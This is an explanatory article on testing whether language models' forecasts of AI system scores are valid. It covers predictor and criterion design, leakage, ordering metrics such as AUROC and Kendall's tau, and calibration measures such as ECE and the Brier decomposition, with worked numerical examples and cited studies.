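# Testing whether a model's predicted scores match another system's actual performance

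## Predictor, target and criterion

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. A user can ask it to forecast how well it or another AI system will score on a task. To test the forecast, researchers record it and then compare it with the actual score. Much of the vocabulary for that comparison comes from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, which has long dealt with the same problem in school and employment tests.

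In one setup, before a small language model answers a medical question, a second model forecasts the grade that the answer will get. The second model receives the question and a summary of the small model's grades on earlier questions, and replies with one word: great, ok or bad. The small model then writes its answer, and a third model grades it on the same scale. The forecast is right if it matches that grade. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) includes an instruction for this setup, although in its main experiments each model forecast its own grade.

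The second model is the predictor, and the small model is the target. The medical question is the item, and the grade is the criterion, the observed score used to check the prediction. When a model predicts its own score, it is both predictor and target.

The third model is a judge model, a language model that grades the outputs of other systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common formats, in which the judge model marks a single answer, picks the better of two, or marks an answer against a reference solution. Ashley and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a rubric of six headings that ranged from accuracy to formatting. An answer rated bad under any heading was graded bad overall. A medically correct answer could therefore fail because it contained unrequested material, and a predictor that considered only medical correctness would have gotten the grade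 wrong. The judge model also graded all the models' answers to a question side by side. In a separate run it graded them one at a time, and its grades then differed less from model to model. This change of procedure also changed the criterion, since a criterion is the score that a particular procedure produces.

The target must be defined just as precisely. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* (AIMS), a Stanford laboratory's contest for programs that forecast test results, defines an AI system as a fixed combination of model, harness, harness version and reasoning effort. The harness is the software through which a model receives its tasks and uses tools. The same model under two harnesses counts as two systems because its scores may differ between them.

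### Kinds of score

The simplest score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A target may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the natural forecast is a probability. A rating has more levels, such as the three grades above or a scale from 1 to 10. The score may also be the rate of some behaviour. For instance, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) recorded whether models answered a question alone or accepted a score loss to consult an expert, and a predictor could try to forecast the share of trials that end in a consultation.

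Finally, the score being predicted can be a benchmark average. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring them, and the average is usually the percentage of items that the target gets right. Forecasting averages and forecasting single items are different skills. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to estimate the accuracy of named AI systems and to rate the difficulty of individual questions. On four of five large benchmarks, the accuracy estimates explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems. The difficulty ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions. A claim that a model "can predict performance" is therefore incomplete without the score and the cases that the predictor has to tell apart.

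### Why people want the forecasts

A new benchmark takes months of work, and running every system on every item takes computing time and often human labour. AIMS launched its contest with *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026), describing the aim as inferring the missing results instead of running every model on every item. The intended users include hospitals and schools, which have to judge whether a system suits their purpose but can run only a few tests. Researchers could use forecasts to decide which experiments to run first.

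Another use is routing. A phone or laptop can run a small model with little computation, and that model handles many questions well. If a forecast indicates that the small model will do badly on a question, the device can send it to a larger model elsewhere. Ashley and colleagues had this use in mind, but they tested only the forecasts and left the complete routing system to later work.

Forecasts would also help with behaviour that is slow or dangerous to observe, such as conduct over a task that lasts for days, or actions that could do damage outside a simulation. The forecast's accuracy matters more here than in routing, because a tester who relies on it may never collect the score that would expose a mistake.

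### What validity means

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the standard procedure. The investigator gives people a test, obtains an independent criterion measure for the same people, and computes a correlation. If the criterion comes some time after the test, the study concerns predictive validity. In their example, an employer gives applicants a test with blocks but is interested only in what the score predicts. If the test and criterion come at essentially the same time, the study concerns concurrent validity. This matters when one test is to replace another, as when a school substitutes a multiple-choice spelling test for dictation.

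With language models, the forecast takes the place of the block score, and the items or targets take the place of the applicants. Predictive validity is then the degree to which forecasts made beforehand track the criterion measured afterwards. Some AI papers, such as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), instead use the term for how well a benchmark score predicts performance in real use. The benchmark score is the test in that usage, but it is the criterion when a model forecasts it.

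Many studies use scores that already existed when the predictor made its forecast, because collecting old results is easier than waiting for new ones. In the main comparison by Shan and colleagues, all the systems and all seven benchmarks predated the end of Claude's training data. The prompt contained no results from those benchmarks, but the training text may have. This kind of prior exposure is called leakage. An employer does not face it, because an applicant's future performance review has not been written yet. For a language model, making the forecast before anyone has the score rules out leakage completely. Keeping the scores private, as AIMS does, is nearly as good. Leaving published scores out of the prompt is a much weaker safeguard.

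Reliability is a separate property. A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when someone repeats it. In *SanSi* (2026), a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded 500 answers a second time under a differently worded instruction and assigned the same label to 97.4% of them. Agreement between graders is another form of reliability. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two authors graded 235 model responses and agreed on 95.7% of them. A judge model agreed with one author on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%.

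A forecast can be reliable without being valid. A predictor that replies "great" to every question is perfectly repeatable but gives no information about which answers will be good. Low reliability in the criterion makes a good predictor look worse than it is, because no predictor can forecast a grader's random errors.

Validity also belongs to a particular use of a score rather than to the test itself. The *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, makes this a general rule, and therefore refers to kinds of evidence for validity where older texts refer to kinds of validity. Cronbach and Meehl made a related distinction using a hypothetical test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation, reported with the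 conditions of the experiment, is enough to support a claim about sweating. It is only initial evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because other explanations fit the same correlation.

A correlation between a language model's forecasts and a judge model's grades shows only that the forecasts and grades are related. Concluding from it that the model knows its own limits, or another system's, is an interpretation that needs evidence against other explanations.

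### What the predictor may see

Two studies may report the same correlation but test very different abilities because they gave the predictor different information. At a minimum, the predictor gets a description of the task. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) provided only this in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, and removed the benchmark's name and all results from the descriptions. The predictor sees none of the questions and has to reason from what tasks of that kind are usually like.

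A predictor that is given the exact item can estimate how hard that particular question is. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two models to forecast whether a named model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Such a predictor can take a shortcut by trying the question itself and using its own success or failure as a guide to the target's.

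The predictor may also receive the target's past record. Ashley and colleagues supplied it as a "report card" that gave the target's most frequent grade on each of five sets of questions. The card for Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, read "ok" for factual trivia and "bad" for medicine, competition mathematics, university exam questions and scientific programming. A predictor could do well by recognising a question's subject and copying the matching grade, without considering the question itself. AIMS instead supplies up to 31 graded answers by the same system on the same benchmark. It splits the questions into two halves beforehand, reveals answers from one half and scores forecasts on the other, so the predictor never forecasts a result it has already seen.

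A system's name can give the predictor some information about its past performance if the predictor's training text discussed that system. Shan and colleagues gave Claude the same five sample questions each time and varied the other information about the system. Claude put 81.7% of pairs of systems in the right order when only the name was added, and 82.0% when the provider, release date and settings were added too. A study that names its targets therefore gives the predictor more information than the item contains, even if it supplies no scores.

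The last possibility is that the predictor reads the target's finished output. It then assesses whether the answer is good, as a judge model does, rather than forecasting what the target will do. Xiao and colleagues ran their experiment both with and without the answers in view. When the predictors could see the answers, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at telling which were correct, whether the answers were Llama's or Qwen's. The researchers attributed the gap to subject knowledge, because a model that can work out the right answer can check someone else's, and Qwen scored 83.5% on MMLU while Llama scored 78.3%. When they withheld the answers, the two models predicted about equally well. If their explanation is right, much of what the version with visible answers measured was each predictor's own ability to answer the questions.

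Assessment lets a system hold back an answer that is probably wrong or ask for a second attempt. In psychometric terms, it resembles the concurrent case, in which a measure that is easier to obtain stands in for one that is harder to obtain. But it can't save the work of producing the answer, and success at it isn't evidence that a model can predict performance in advance. An analyst can't distinguish assessment from prediction by the statistics, because both involve computing the same measures from predictions and outcomes, so the analyst has to check what the prompt contained.

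### Three questions for any claim of validity

One criterion is whether the predictor puts the cases in the right order. Suppose a target scores 30, 40 and 50% on three benchmarks, and the predictor forecast 60, 70 and 80%. Each forecast is 30 points too high, but the order is correct, so someone who wants to find the target's weakest benchmark can use the forecasts without adjusting them.

Predicted values can be wrong even when their order is right. In the same example, every forecast is 30 points too high, so someone who needs to know whether the target passes half of the items would be wrong on the first two benchmarks. The opposite can also happen. If a target answers 70% of questions correctly, a predictor that gives every question a 70% chance is right on average but can't tell easy questions from hard ones, so it is useless for routing. A study that reports only the accuracy of the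 order or only the accuracy of the values therefore doesn't show whether the other is right. Shan and colleagues, for instance, report a share of differences that is calculated after removing the average error, so a predictor that overrated every system by the same amount would score no worse on it.

A predictor's forecasts can correlate reasonably well with a target's scores without reflecting anything specific to that target. For example, a predictor may correctly forecast that a small model will fail at competition mathematics and manage factual trivia, but the same forecast would fit almost any small model. The predictor may be relying on how hard the items are for everyone, or on how it would perform itself. Comparing one predictor's forecasts with one target's scores cannot show whether this is happening. The tester has to either try the same predictor on other targets, to see whether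 its forecasts change with the scores, or try other predictors on the same target, to see whether they do as well.

Withholding the target's identity is a simple version of the first change. When Shan and colleagues removed the name, provider and release date in a set of 71 cases, Claude's estimates became almost as poor as a single constant guess, so the estimates depended on which system it was. But Claude may have used the identity only to infer the system's age and size, since a name often reveals how new a system is and whether it is the large or the small version, and newer and larger systems tend to score higher. Showing that the predictor uses anything more specific requires comparing it with a forecast based on age and size alone.

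## Ordering: do higher predictions go with higher scores?

Discrimination is how well predictions put cases in the right order, regardless of whether the predicted values are accurate. Four statistics measure it, and which to use depends mainly on the kind of score.

### Four measures of order

Pearson correlation uses each value's distance from the average. If pᵢ is the prediction for case i, sᵢ is its score, and p̄ and s̄ are the averages, then:

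r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

The numerator grows when above-average predictions go with above-average scores, and the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means all cases lie on a rising straight line. Pearson suits scores where the differences between values have a clear meaning, such as benchmark percentages.

Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to ranks. Suppose five cases score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the predictions are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The predictions put the cases in the right order, so Spearman is 1, but Pearson is 0.91 because the last point is off the line through the other four. Extreme values affect Pearson more than other values do, so *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) recommends ranks for comparing models on the same benchmark. Ranks also suit ratings from 1 to 10,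 because the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 8 to 9.

Pairwise accuracy is the easiest to interpret. It takes every possible pair of cases and counts how often the higher prediction goes with the higher score:

pairwise accuracy = pairs in the right order / all pairs

*Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) uses pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs put in the right order, to check automatic ratings of translation systems against human ones. Kendall's tau, also common in that field, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 80% gives a tau of 0.6.

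AUROC is for scores with only two values, such as right and wrong. It compares each success with each failure and ignores all other pairs:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success has the higher prediction + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet. Someone draws one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bets that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets they would win, and guessing would give 0.5.

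### Three predictors compared

Suppose a target's answers to five questions score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. The table compares three predictors. For AUROC, only the answer that scored 6 counts as a success.

| Predictor | Predictions | Pearson | Spearman | Pairwise accuracy | AUROC | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 4 |
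| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | undefined | undefined | 0 of 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| C | 3, 2, 4, 6, 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

Predictor A is perfect by every measure of order, but each prediction is 4 points too high. Predictor B has a much smaller error because it always predicts the average score, but this means it doesn't rank the answers at all. Its correlations are undefined because predictions that never vary make the formula's denominator zero. Predictor C has the smallest error and puts only two pairs of neighbouring answers in the wrong order.

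AUROC also depends on the pass mark. If a 5 counts as a success too, C's AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1, because both successes now have higher predictions than all three failures. C still gives the 5 a higher prediction than the 6, but AUROC doesn't count this error because it only compares successes with failures. Reducing a score with many levels to pass or fail discards information.

Real studies also find scores that are ordered well but don't agree closely. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judge models with human graders. The grades of 36 models correlated with the human grades at 0.80 or more, but only 27 of those models also passed a second test, based on how often a model and a human gave the same grade. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of whether language models can build small benchmarks, reports the average error and its direction along with the rank correlation, which lets a reader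 tell A from C.

### Ties

Language models often give the same rating to many cases, and how the analyst counts those ties can decide the result. All 10 of Predictor B's pairs are ties, so it scores 0 out of 10 if a tie counts as wrong and 5 out of 10 if a tie counts as half right. If the analyst drops ties, there are no pairs left to score.

Dropping ties also makes a measure easy to game. Suppose C predicts 3, 3, 4, 6 and 6, which turns its two wrongly ordered pairs into ties. The other eight pairs are in the right order, so its accuracy without ties is 100%, although its predictions contain no new information about the answers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) showed that some versions of Kendall's tau have similar weaknesses, and proposed a pairwise accuracy that credits a predicted tie only when the two actual scores are equal.

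In extreme cases, nearly all the predictions are the same. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports small models that put 87 to 97% of their confidence ratings at the top of the scale. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, but the ranking depended on the remaining 3 to 13% of answers.

Ties also limit what a user can do with a good ranking. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), one Gemini model's stated confidence ranked its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions well but provided only two distinct cutoffs for accepting an answer, so a user could not have accepted exactly the best 70% of answers. Combining the model's answers to several smaller questions raised the number of cutoffs to 248 but did not improve the ranking.

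### Systems, items and pooled data

A correlation also depends on what counts as a case. Suppose a predictor forecasts the scores of three targets on the same three items:

| Target | Scores on items 1, 2, 3 | Predictions | Correlation across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Y | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | −1 |
| Z | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | −1 |

The three target systems have average scores of 2, 5 and 8. Their average predictions are the same, so the correlation across systems is exactly 1. Within each system the correlation is −1, because the predictor ranks the easiest item as the hardest and the hardest as the easiest. Pooling all nine cases gives 0.8. Someone could rely on these predictions to choose a system, but would do better to reverse them when deciding which questions system Y can handle.

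*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) defines two correlations for testing automatic ratings of summaries. The system-level correlation averages each system's scores over all documents before correlating. The summary-level correlation is computed across systems for each document, then averaged over documents. Both equal 1 in the example above because they compare systems with one another, so neither would reveal that the predictor ranks the items in reverse order.

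Item-level prediction is often much harder. Shan and colleagues, for example, found that Claude could explain most of the differences between systems but few of those between questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) found a similar gap using a measure computed from models' answer probabilities. Whole benchmarks ranked in broadly the same order across models. On single questions, the average rank correlation between pairs of small models was only 0.03 to 0.18, so one model's values were of little use for predicting another's.

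### Restricted range

Correlations fall when the cases have similar scores, even if the predictor is no worse. If we keep only the answers that scored 4, 5 and 6 in the first example, predictor C's correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.5. Its predictions are the same, but the easy comparisons between low and high scores are gone.

The effect can be large. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) studied ROUGE, which rates a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. On a dataset of 25 systems, ROUGE and human judges ordered the systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.73. When the researchers kept only pairs of systems within half a ROUGE point of each other, about the size of the average improvement in published papers, tau fell to 0.0. On another dataset, the tau for BERTScore, a newer measure, fell from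 0.77 to 0.42 when they kept only the closest 20% of pairs. These estimates are rough, because few pairs remained and the human ratings may be too noisy to separate such similar systems. But they show why a high correlation over a mixed group doesn't establish that a predictor can choose between two strong candidates.

Conversely, a study can raise its correlation by including more varied systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that this can happen even when a judge model can't distinguish the best systems at all. Anyone comparing correlations from two studies therefore needs to know how widely the scores varied in each.

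### How precise is a correlation from 25 systems?

A study may have thousands of items but only a few systems, and for a claim about systems it is the number of systems that limits precision. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval around a Pearson correlation is:

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

Here n is the number of cases, artanh stretches the scale near 1 so that the errors are roughly even, and tanh converts the result back. With 25 systems and a correlation of 0.8, the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.91. With a correlation of 0.5, it runs from 0.13 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. With 100 systems, the interval for a correlation of 0.8 would narrow to between 0.72 and 0.86. For the five answers in the first example, the interval for C's correlation of 0.8 runs from −0.28 to 0.99.

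This formula assumes that scores are normally distributed, and it doesn't directly account for how each system's average would change with a different set of items. The alternative is bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the correlation for each. In 2021, Deutsch and colleagues tested several versions by computing an interval on half the data and checking whether it contained the correlation in the other half. On the dataset with 25 systems, the 95% intervals contained that correlation 68% of the time when only documents were resampled, 80% when only systems were, and 94% when both were. Intervals from the formula contained it 85% of the time.

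The resulting intervals were wide. For one version of ROUGE, the interval for tau ran from 0.49 to 0.74 on a dataset with 58 systems, and from −0.09 to 0.84 on one with 16. The second interval means that ROUGE might order from 9% to 54% of pairs differently from human judges.

Small numbers of systems also make differences between predictors look larger than they are. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judge models with human votes on nine systems. Two judges reached a tau of 0.889 and two reached 0.667, but the higher-scoring judges agreed with the human ranking on only four more of the 36 pairs of systems. Every judge's result was also within the range that randomly placed errors would produce, so it was impossible to tell from the ranking alone whether a judge was biased or just noisy.

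### Rating effort instead of confidence

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of self-ratings by AUROC. It tested 12 models, from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 38 tasks in eight domains that included coding, science and understanding people. The easier tasks, called Standard, came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The Hard tasks came from more difficult tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each domain had about 400 items at each level.

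In a single reply, each model answered the question and then rated seven things from 1 to 10. Four concerned competence: how much effort it had spent, how well it had understood the problem, how able it was to solve it, and how confident it was that its answer was correct. The other three were how pleasant the task was, whether it helped the model's goals, and how it affected the model's self-esteem. Confidence always came last so that it would not influence the other ratings. The researchers used each rating to predict which answers were wrong. They reversed the effort scale because they expected high effort to go with failure. They treated the ratings only as possible signals and did not claim that a model experiences effort or self-esteem.

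For most models, at least one of the other six ratings had a higher AUROC than confidence. On Standard tasks, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points for the three proprietary models and 8.4 points for the nine open ones. On Hard tasks, the average gaps were 6.7 and 8.9 points. Effort and ability were most often the best ratings, while the three emotional ratings added little. In a test of four models on a smaller set of tasks, effort and ability also did about as well as, and sometimes better than, confidence obtained with more elaborate prompts, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or several guesses.

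These gains are somewhat overstated, because they come from choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. It is fairer to choose the rating in advance. The researchers reported AUROC for 17 overlapping categories of task, based for example on the kind of knowledge or reasoning required. Effort averaged 0.682 and confidence 0.664. Effort was clearly better on tasks that involve following a procedure (0.77 against 0.68) but much worse on factual knowledge (0.68 against 0.83). A model may recall a wrong fact as easily as a right one, which would explain why effort helps so little there.

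Part of effort's advantage over confidence may come from having fewer tied ratings. Models gave the highest possible confidence rating to 37.3% of answers and the lowest possible effort rating to only 6.0%. Confidence predicted failure better on tasks where the confidence ratings varied more, but effort showed no such relationship.

Combining the ratings helped only when a program learned how to weight them. A plain average of all seven was worse than confidence alone. Gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, raised AUROC over confidence by 0.05 for proprietary models and 0.11 for open ones on Standard tasks, and by 0.11 and 0.17 on Hard tasks. Gradient boosting needs graded answers to learn from, and its gains may also depend on the mixture of tasks. Combining the ratings within a single category, using a simpler method, improved on the best single rating by only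 0.004 to 0.059.

### What a high AUROC leaves open

The main results pool items from very different tasks. On the Standard tasks, the models averaged 94% on recognising a speaker's intent and 4% on giving the pronunciation of Japanese characters. Ratings that were low for every pronunciation question and high for every intent question could produce a high AUROC without distinguishing good answers from bad ones within either task. This seems to have affected the results, because AUROC tended to be higher in domains whose tasks varied more in difficulty, with rank correlations of about 0.5 for the competence ratings.

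Even within a task, a rating may reflect how hard an item is for everyone. To test this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rate each item's difficulty for a language model and for a college graduate. They then measured how much each self-rating improved the fit of a statistical model that already included those difficulty ratings, with 0 meaning no improvement. The effort rating added 0.0075 on Standard tasks and 0.0059 on Hard ones, compared with 0.088 and 0.083 when the statistical model included only the lengths of the prompt and response. Most of what the effort rating predicted could therefore also be predicted from an outside judgement of difficulty. The effort rating still added some information, but on Hard tasks the addition was statistically significant for only six of the 12 models.

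The models also gave these ratings after answering, so the results concern assessment rather than prediction. In a separate experiment on the Hard tasks, six models gave their ratings first and could then decline to answer. The researchers ranked the questions by each rating and measured accuracy as they kept more of them. Effort ranked the questions better than confidence for only two of the six models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Asking for effort, ability and confidence together gave the best ranking for four. So effort mostly lost its advantage over confidence when the ratings came before the answers, as routing requires, but asking for several ratings still helped.

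Finally, a predictor can have a high AUROC even if all its ratings are too high, as predictor A does. AUROC is also unaffected by how common failures are, as *Operadic consistency* (2026) notes, but the failure rate matters to a user who acts on the predictions. Suppose a cutoff catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the cutoff flags 500 answers, and 400 of them are wrong. If only 50 are wrong, the same cutoff flags 230 answers, and only 40 of them are wrong.

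## Calibration: do predicted values match observed values?

A predictor is calibrated if, for each value it predicts, the observed outcomes average about that value. For example, tasks with a predicted 70% chance of success should succeed about 70% of the time. If the predictor gives twenty answers a predicted rating of 7, their actual scores should average about 7, although individual answers may score 5 or 9. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) develops a general theory of calibration for numerical outcomes that includes this definition.

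Many studies check only whether the average forecast equals the overall success rate, and call a predictor overconfident if its average is too high. A predictor can pass this weaker check without being calibrated. Suppose half the tasks look easy and half look hard, and the target succeeds on 55% of each half. If a predictor forecasts 90% for the tasks that look easy and 20% for the rest, its average forecast is 55%, but each forecast is 35 points off the success rate for its half.

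Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful. Predictor B in the earlier comparison always forecast the average score, so it was calibrated but couldn't rank the answers.

### Drawing a calibration plot

A calibration plot, also known as a reliability diagram, compares predicted values with observed ones. For forecasts of success, it takes five steps:

1. Pair each forecast with its outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.
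2. Sort the pairs into bins by forecast, such as 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on.
3. In each bin, compute the average forecast and the share of successes.
4. Plot one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of successes on the vertical axis.
5. Draw the diagonal, where the two are equal, and note how many cases each point represents.

Points below the diagonal mean the forecasts are too high, and points above it mean they are too low. For ratings, the vertical axis shows the average score instead.

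Suppose a predictor forecasts a 0.9 chance of success for 50 tasks, and 35 succeed. It forecasts a 0.5 chance for another 50, and 20 succeed. The plot has one point at 0.9 across and 0.7 up, and another at 0.5 across and 0.4 up. Both lie below the diagonal, so the predictor is overconfident in both groups.

The predictor here uses only two values, so there is no need to choose bins. Language models often use only a few values for most of their ratings. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those were correct. A plot of such ratings has one or two points based on many cases and several based on very few.

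Points from small bins are unreliable. If a bin holds 10 cases and the true success rate is 70%, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 40 to 90%. With 100 cases, it would usually be between 61 and 79%. Wider bins hold more cases, but they mix forecasts that may be wrong in different ways.

When forecasts take many different values, the position of the bin edges matters too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one season of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three plots looked very different, and the one with 10 bins had a sharp spike caused by a bin with few forecasts.

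### How expected calibration error misleads

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the plot to one number. It is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average forecast in bin − share of successes in bin|

In the example with 100 tasks, half the cases are 0.2 from the diagonal and half are 0.1 from it, so the ECE is 0.15.

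Random variation makes ECE too high because each distance counts as positive, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated predictor with 200 cases and 15 bins and found that the binned error was consistently large. If a perfectly calibrated predictor makes 100 forecasts, spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.10, so an ECE of 0.10 in a study with 100 tasks isn't evidence of miscalibration. With 1,000 forecasts, chance still produces an average ECE of about 0.03.

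ECE can also be too low, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose a predictor makes 100 forecasts of 62%, of which 68 come true, and 100 forecasts of 68%, of which 62 come true. In the bin from 60 to 70%, the average forecast and the success rate are then both 65%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

The choice of bins also affects the result and can distort comparisons. Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, with 10 bins of equal width, 0.102 with 20 bins of equal width, and 0.051 with 10 bins containing equal numbers of cases. With equal-width bins, asking GPT-5.2 for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 reduced its ECE from 0.082 to 0.054. With equally filled bins, the reduction was only from 0.051 to 0.048, so most of the apparent improvement came from the way the ratings fell into bins.

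Some results are less sensitive to the choice of bins. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed one model's ECE on non-English questions with 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins, and the values stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. A large, consistent error shows up with any choice of bins, but the choice matters more when the error is small or the forecasts cluster on a few values.

Roelofs and colleagues recommend putting the same number of predictions in each bin, which gave less biased estimates in their simulations, and subtracting the expected contribution of chance. However, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the squared version of ECE from a limited sample.

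### Calibration plots without bins

Isotonic regression removes the need to choose bins by assuming only that the success rate never falls as the forecast rises. It uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to find the never-falling curve that best fits the outcomes.

Suppose six tasks have forecasts of 20, 30, 40, 60, 70 and 90%, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The algorithm starts at the lowest forecast. The success at 30% comes before a failure at 40%, which would make the curve fall, so the algorithm merges the two cases into a group with a success rate of 1/2. The failure at 60% is below that rate, so it joins the group and lowers the rate to 1/3. The last two cases are both successes and need no merging. The estimated success rates are 0 for the first case, 1/3 for the three merged cases and 1 for the last two.

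On the plot, merged cases form a horizontal line, which works like a bin whose edges are determined by the data, so two analysts with the same data will always get the same plot. Dimitriadis and colleagues add a band around the diagonal to show how much of the deviation could be chance. They repeatedly simulate outcomes as if the forecasts were calibrated, fit the curve to each set, and shade the range containing 90% of the curves at each forecast value. If the real curve leaves the band, chance is an unlikely explanation. The method also works for ratings, with average scores in place of success rates.

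The assumption of a rising curve can be wrong. If tasks with a forecast of 90% succeed less often than tasks with a forecast of 70%, the algorithm merges them and hides the reversal. The band also assumes that the cases are independent, which may not be true of several questions about the same passage. With few cases, the curve follows the outcomes too closely, as in the six tasks above, where two successes are too few to conclude that forecasts of 70% always come true.

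### Splitting the Brier score

ECE has a further weakness, which is that it ignores discrimination. The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and the success rate among cases with that forecast. Resolution is the average squared gap between those success rates and the overall success rate, or base rate, so it is high when the predictor separates likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by the overall failure rate. It depends only on the outcomes and equals the score of a predictor that always forecasts the base rate.

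In the example with 100 tasks, 55 succeed, so the base rate is 0.55:

| Forecast | Cases | Successes | Success rate | Squared gap from forecast | Squared gap from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.0225 |
| Average | | | | 0.025 | 0.0225 |

Uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, so the Brier score is 0.025 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.25. Calculating the score directly gives the same answer. The 35 successes with a forecast of 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the 15 failures with that forecast contribute 0.81 each, and the 50 forecasts of 0.5 contribute 0.25 each. The total is 25, which divided by 100 tasks is 0.25.

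Always forecasting 0.55 would score 0.2475, which is slightly better. The predictor separates easier tasks from harder ones, but its overconfidence worsens its score by slightly more than this separation improves it.

This happens with real forecasts too. Dimitriadis and colleagues scored 86 rain forecasts for Niamey from a leading European weather centre. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate, because of a calibration error of 0.066. Their resolution of 0.044 was higher than that of two of the three competing methods, although all three had better Brier scores. A user who looked only at the Brier score would have discarded forecasts that separated wet days from dry ones better than most of the competing methods did.

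A low ECE is not enough reason to choose a predictor. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared ways of estimating whether small Qwen2.5 models had answered correctly, including the models' stated confidence, converted to probabilities, and agreement among 10 answers to the same question. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The calibrated confidence values mostly stayed close to the base rate of 28%, which kept their ECE low but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

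Brier scores are comparable only across predictors that forecast the same cases, because uncertainty changes with the success rate. If a target succeeds on 5% of tasks, a predictor that always forecasts 5% gets a score of 0.0475, far better than any in the example above, even though it doesn't distinguish between tasks. Skill scores address this by comparing each predictor with a baseline on the same cases.

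### Why recalibration barely changes the order

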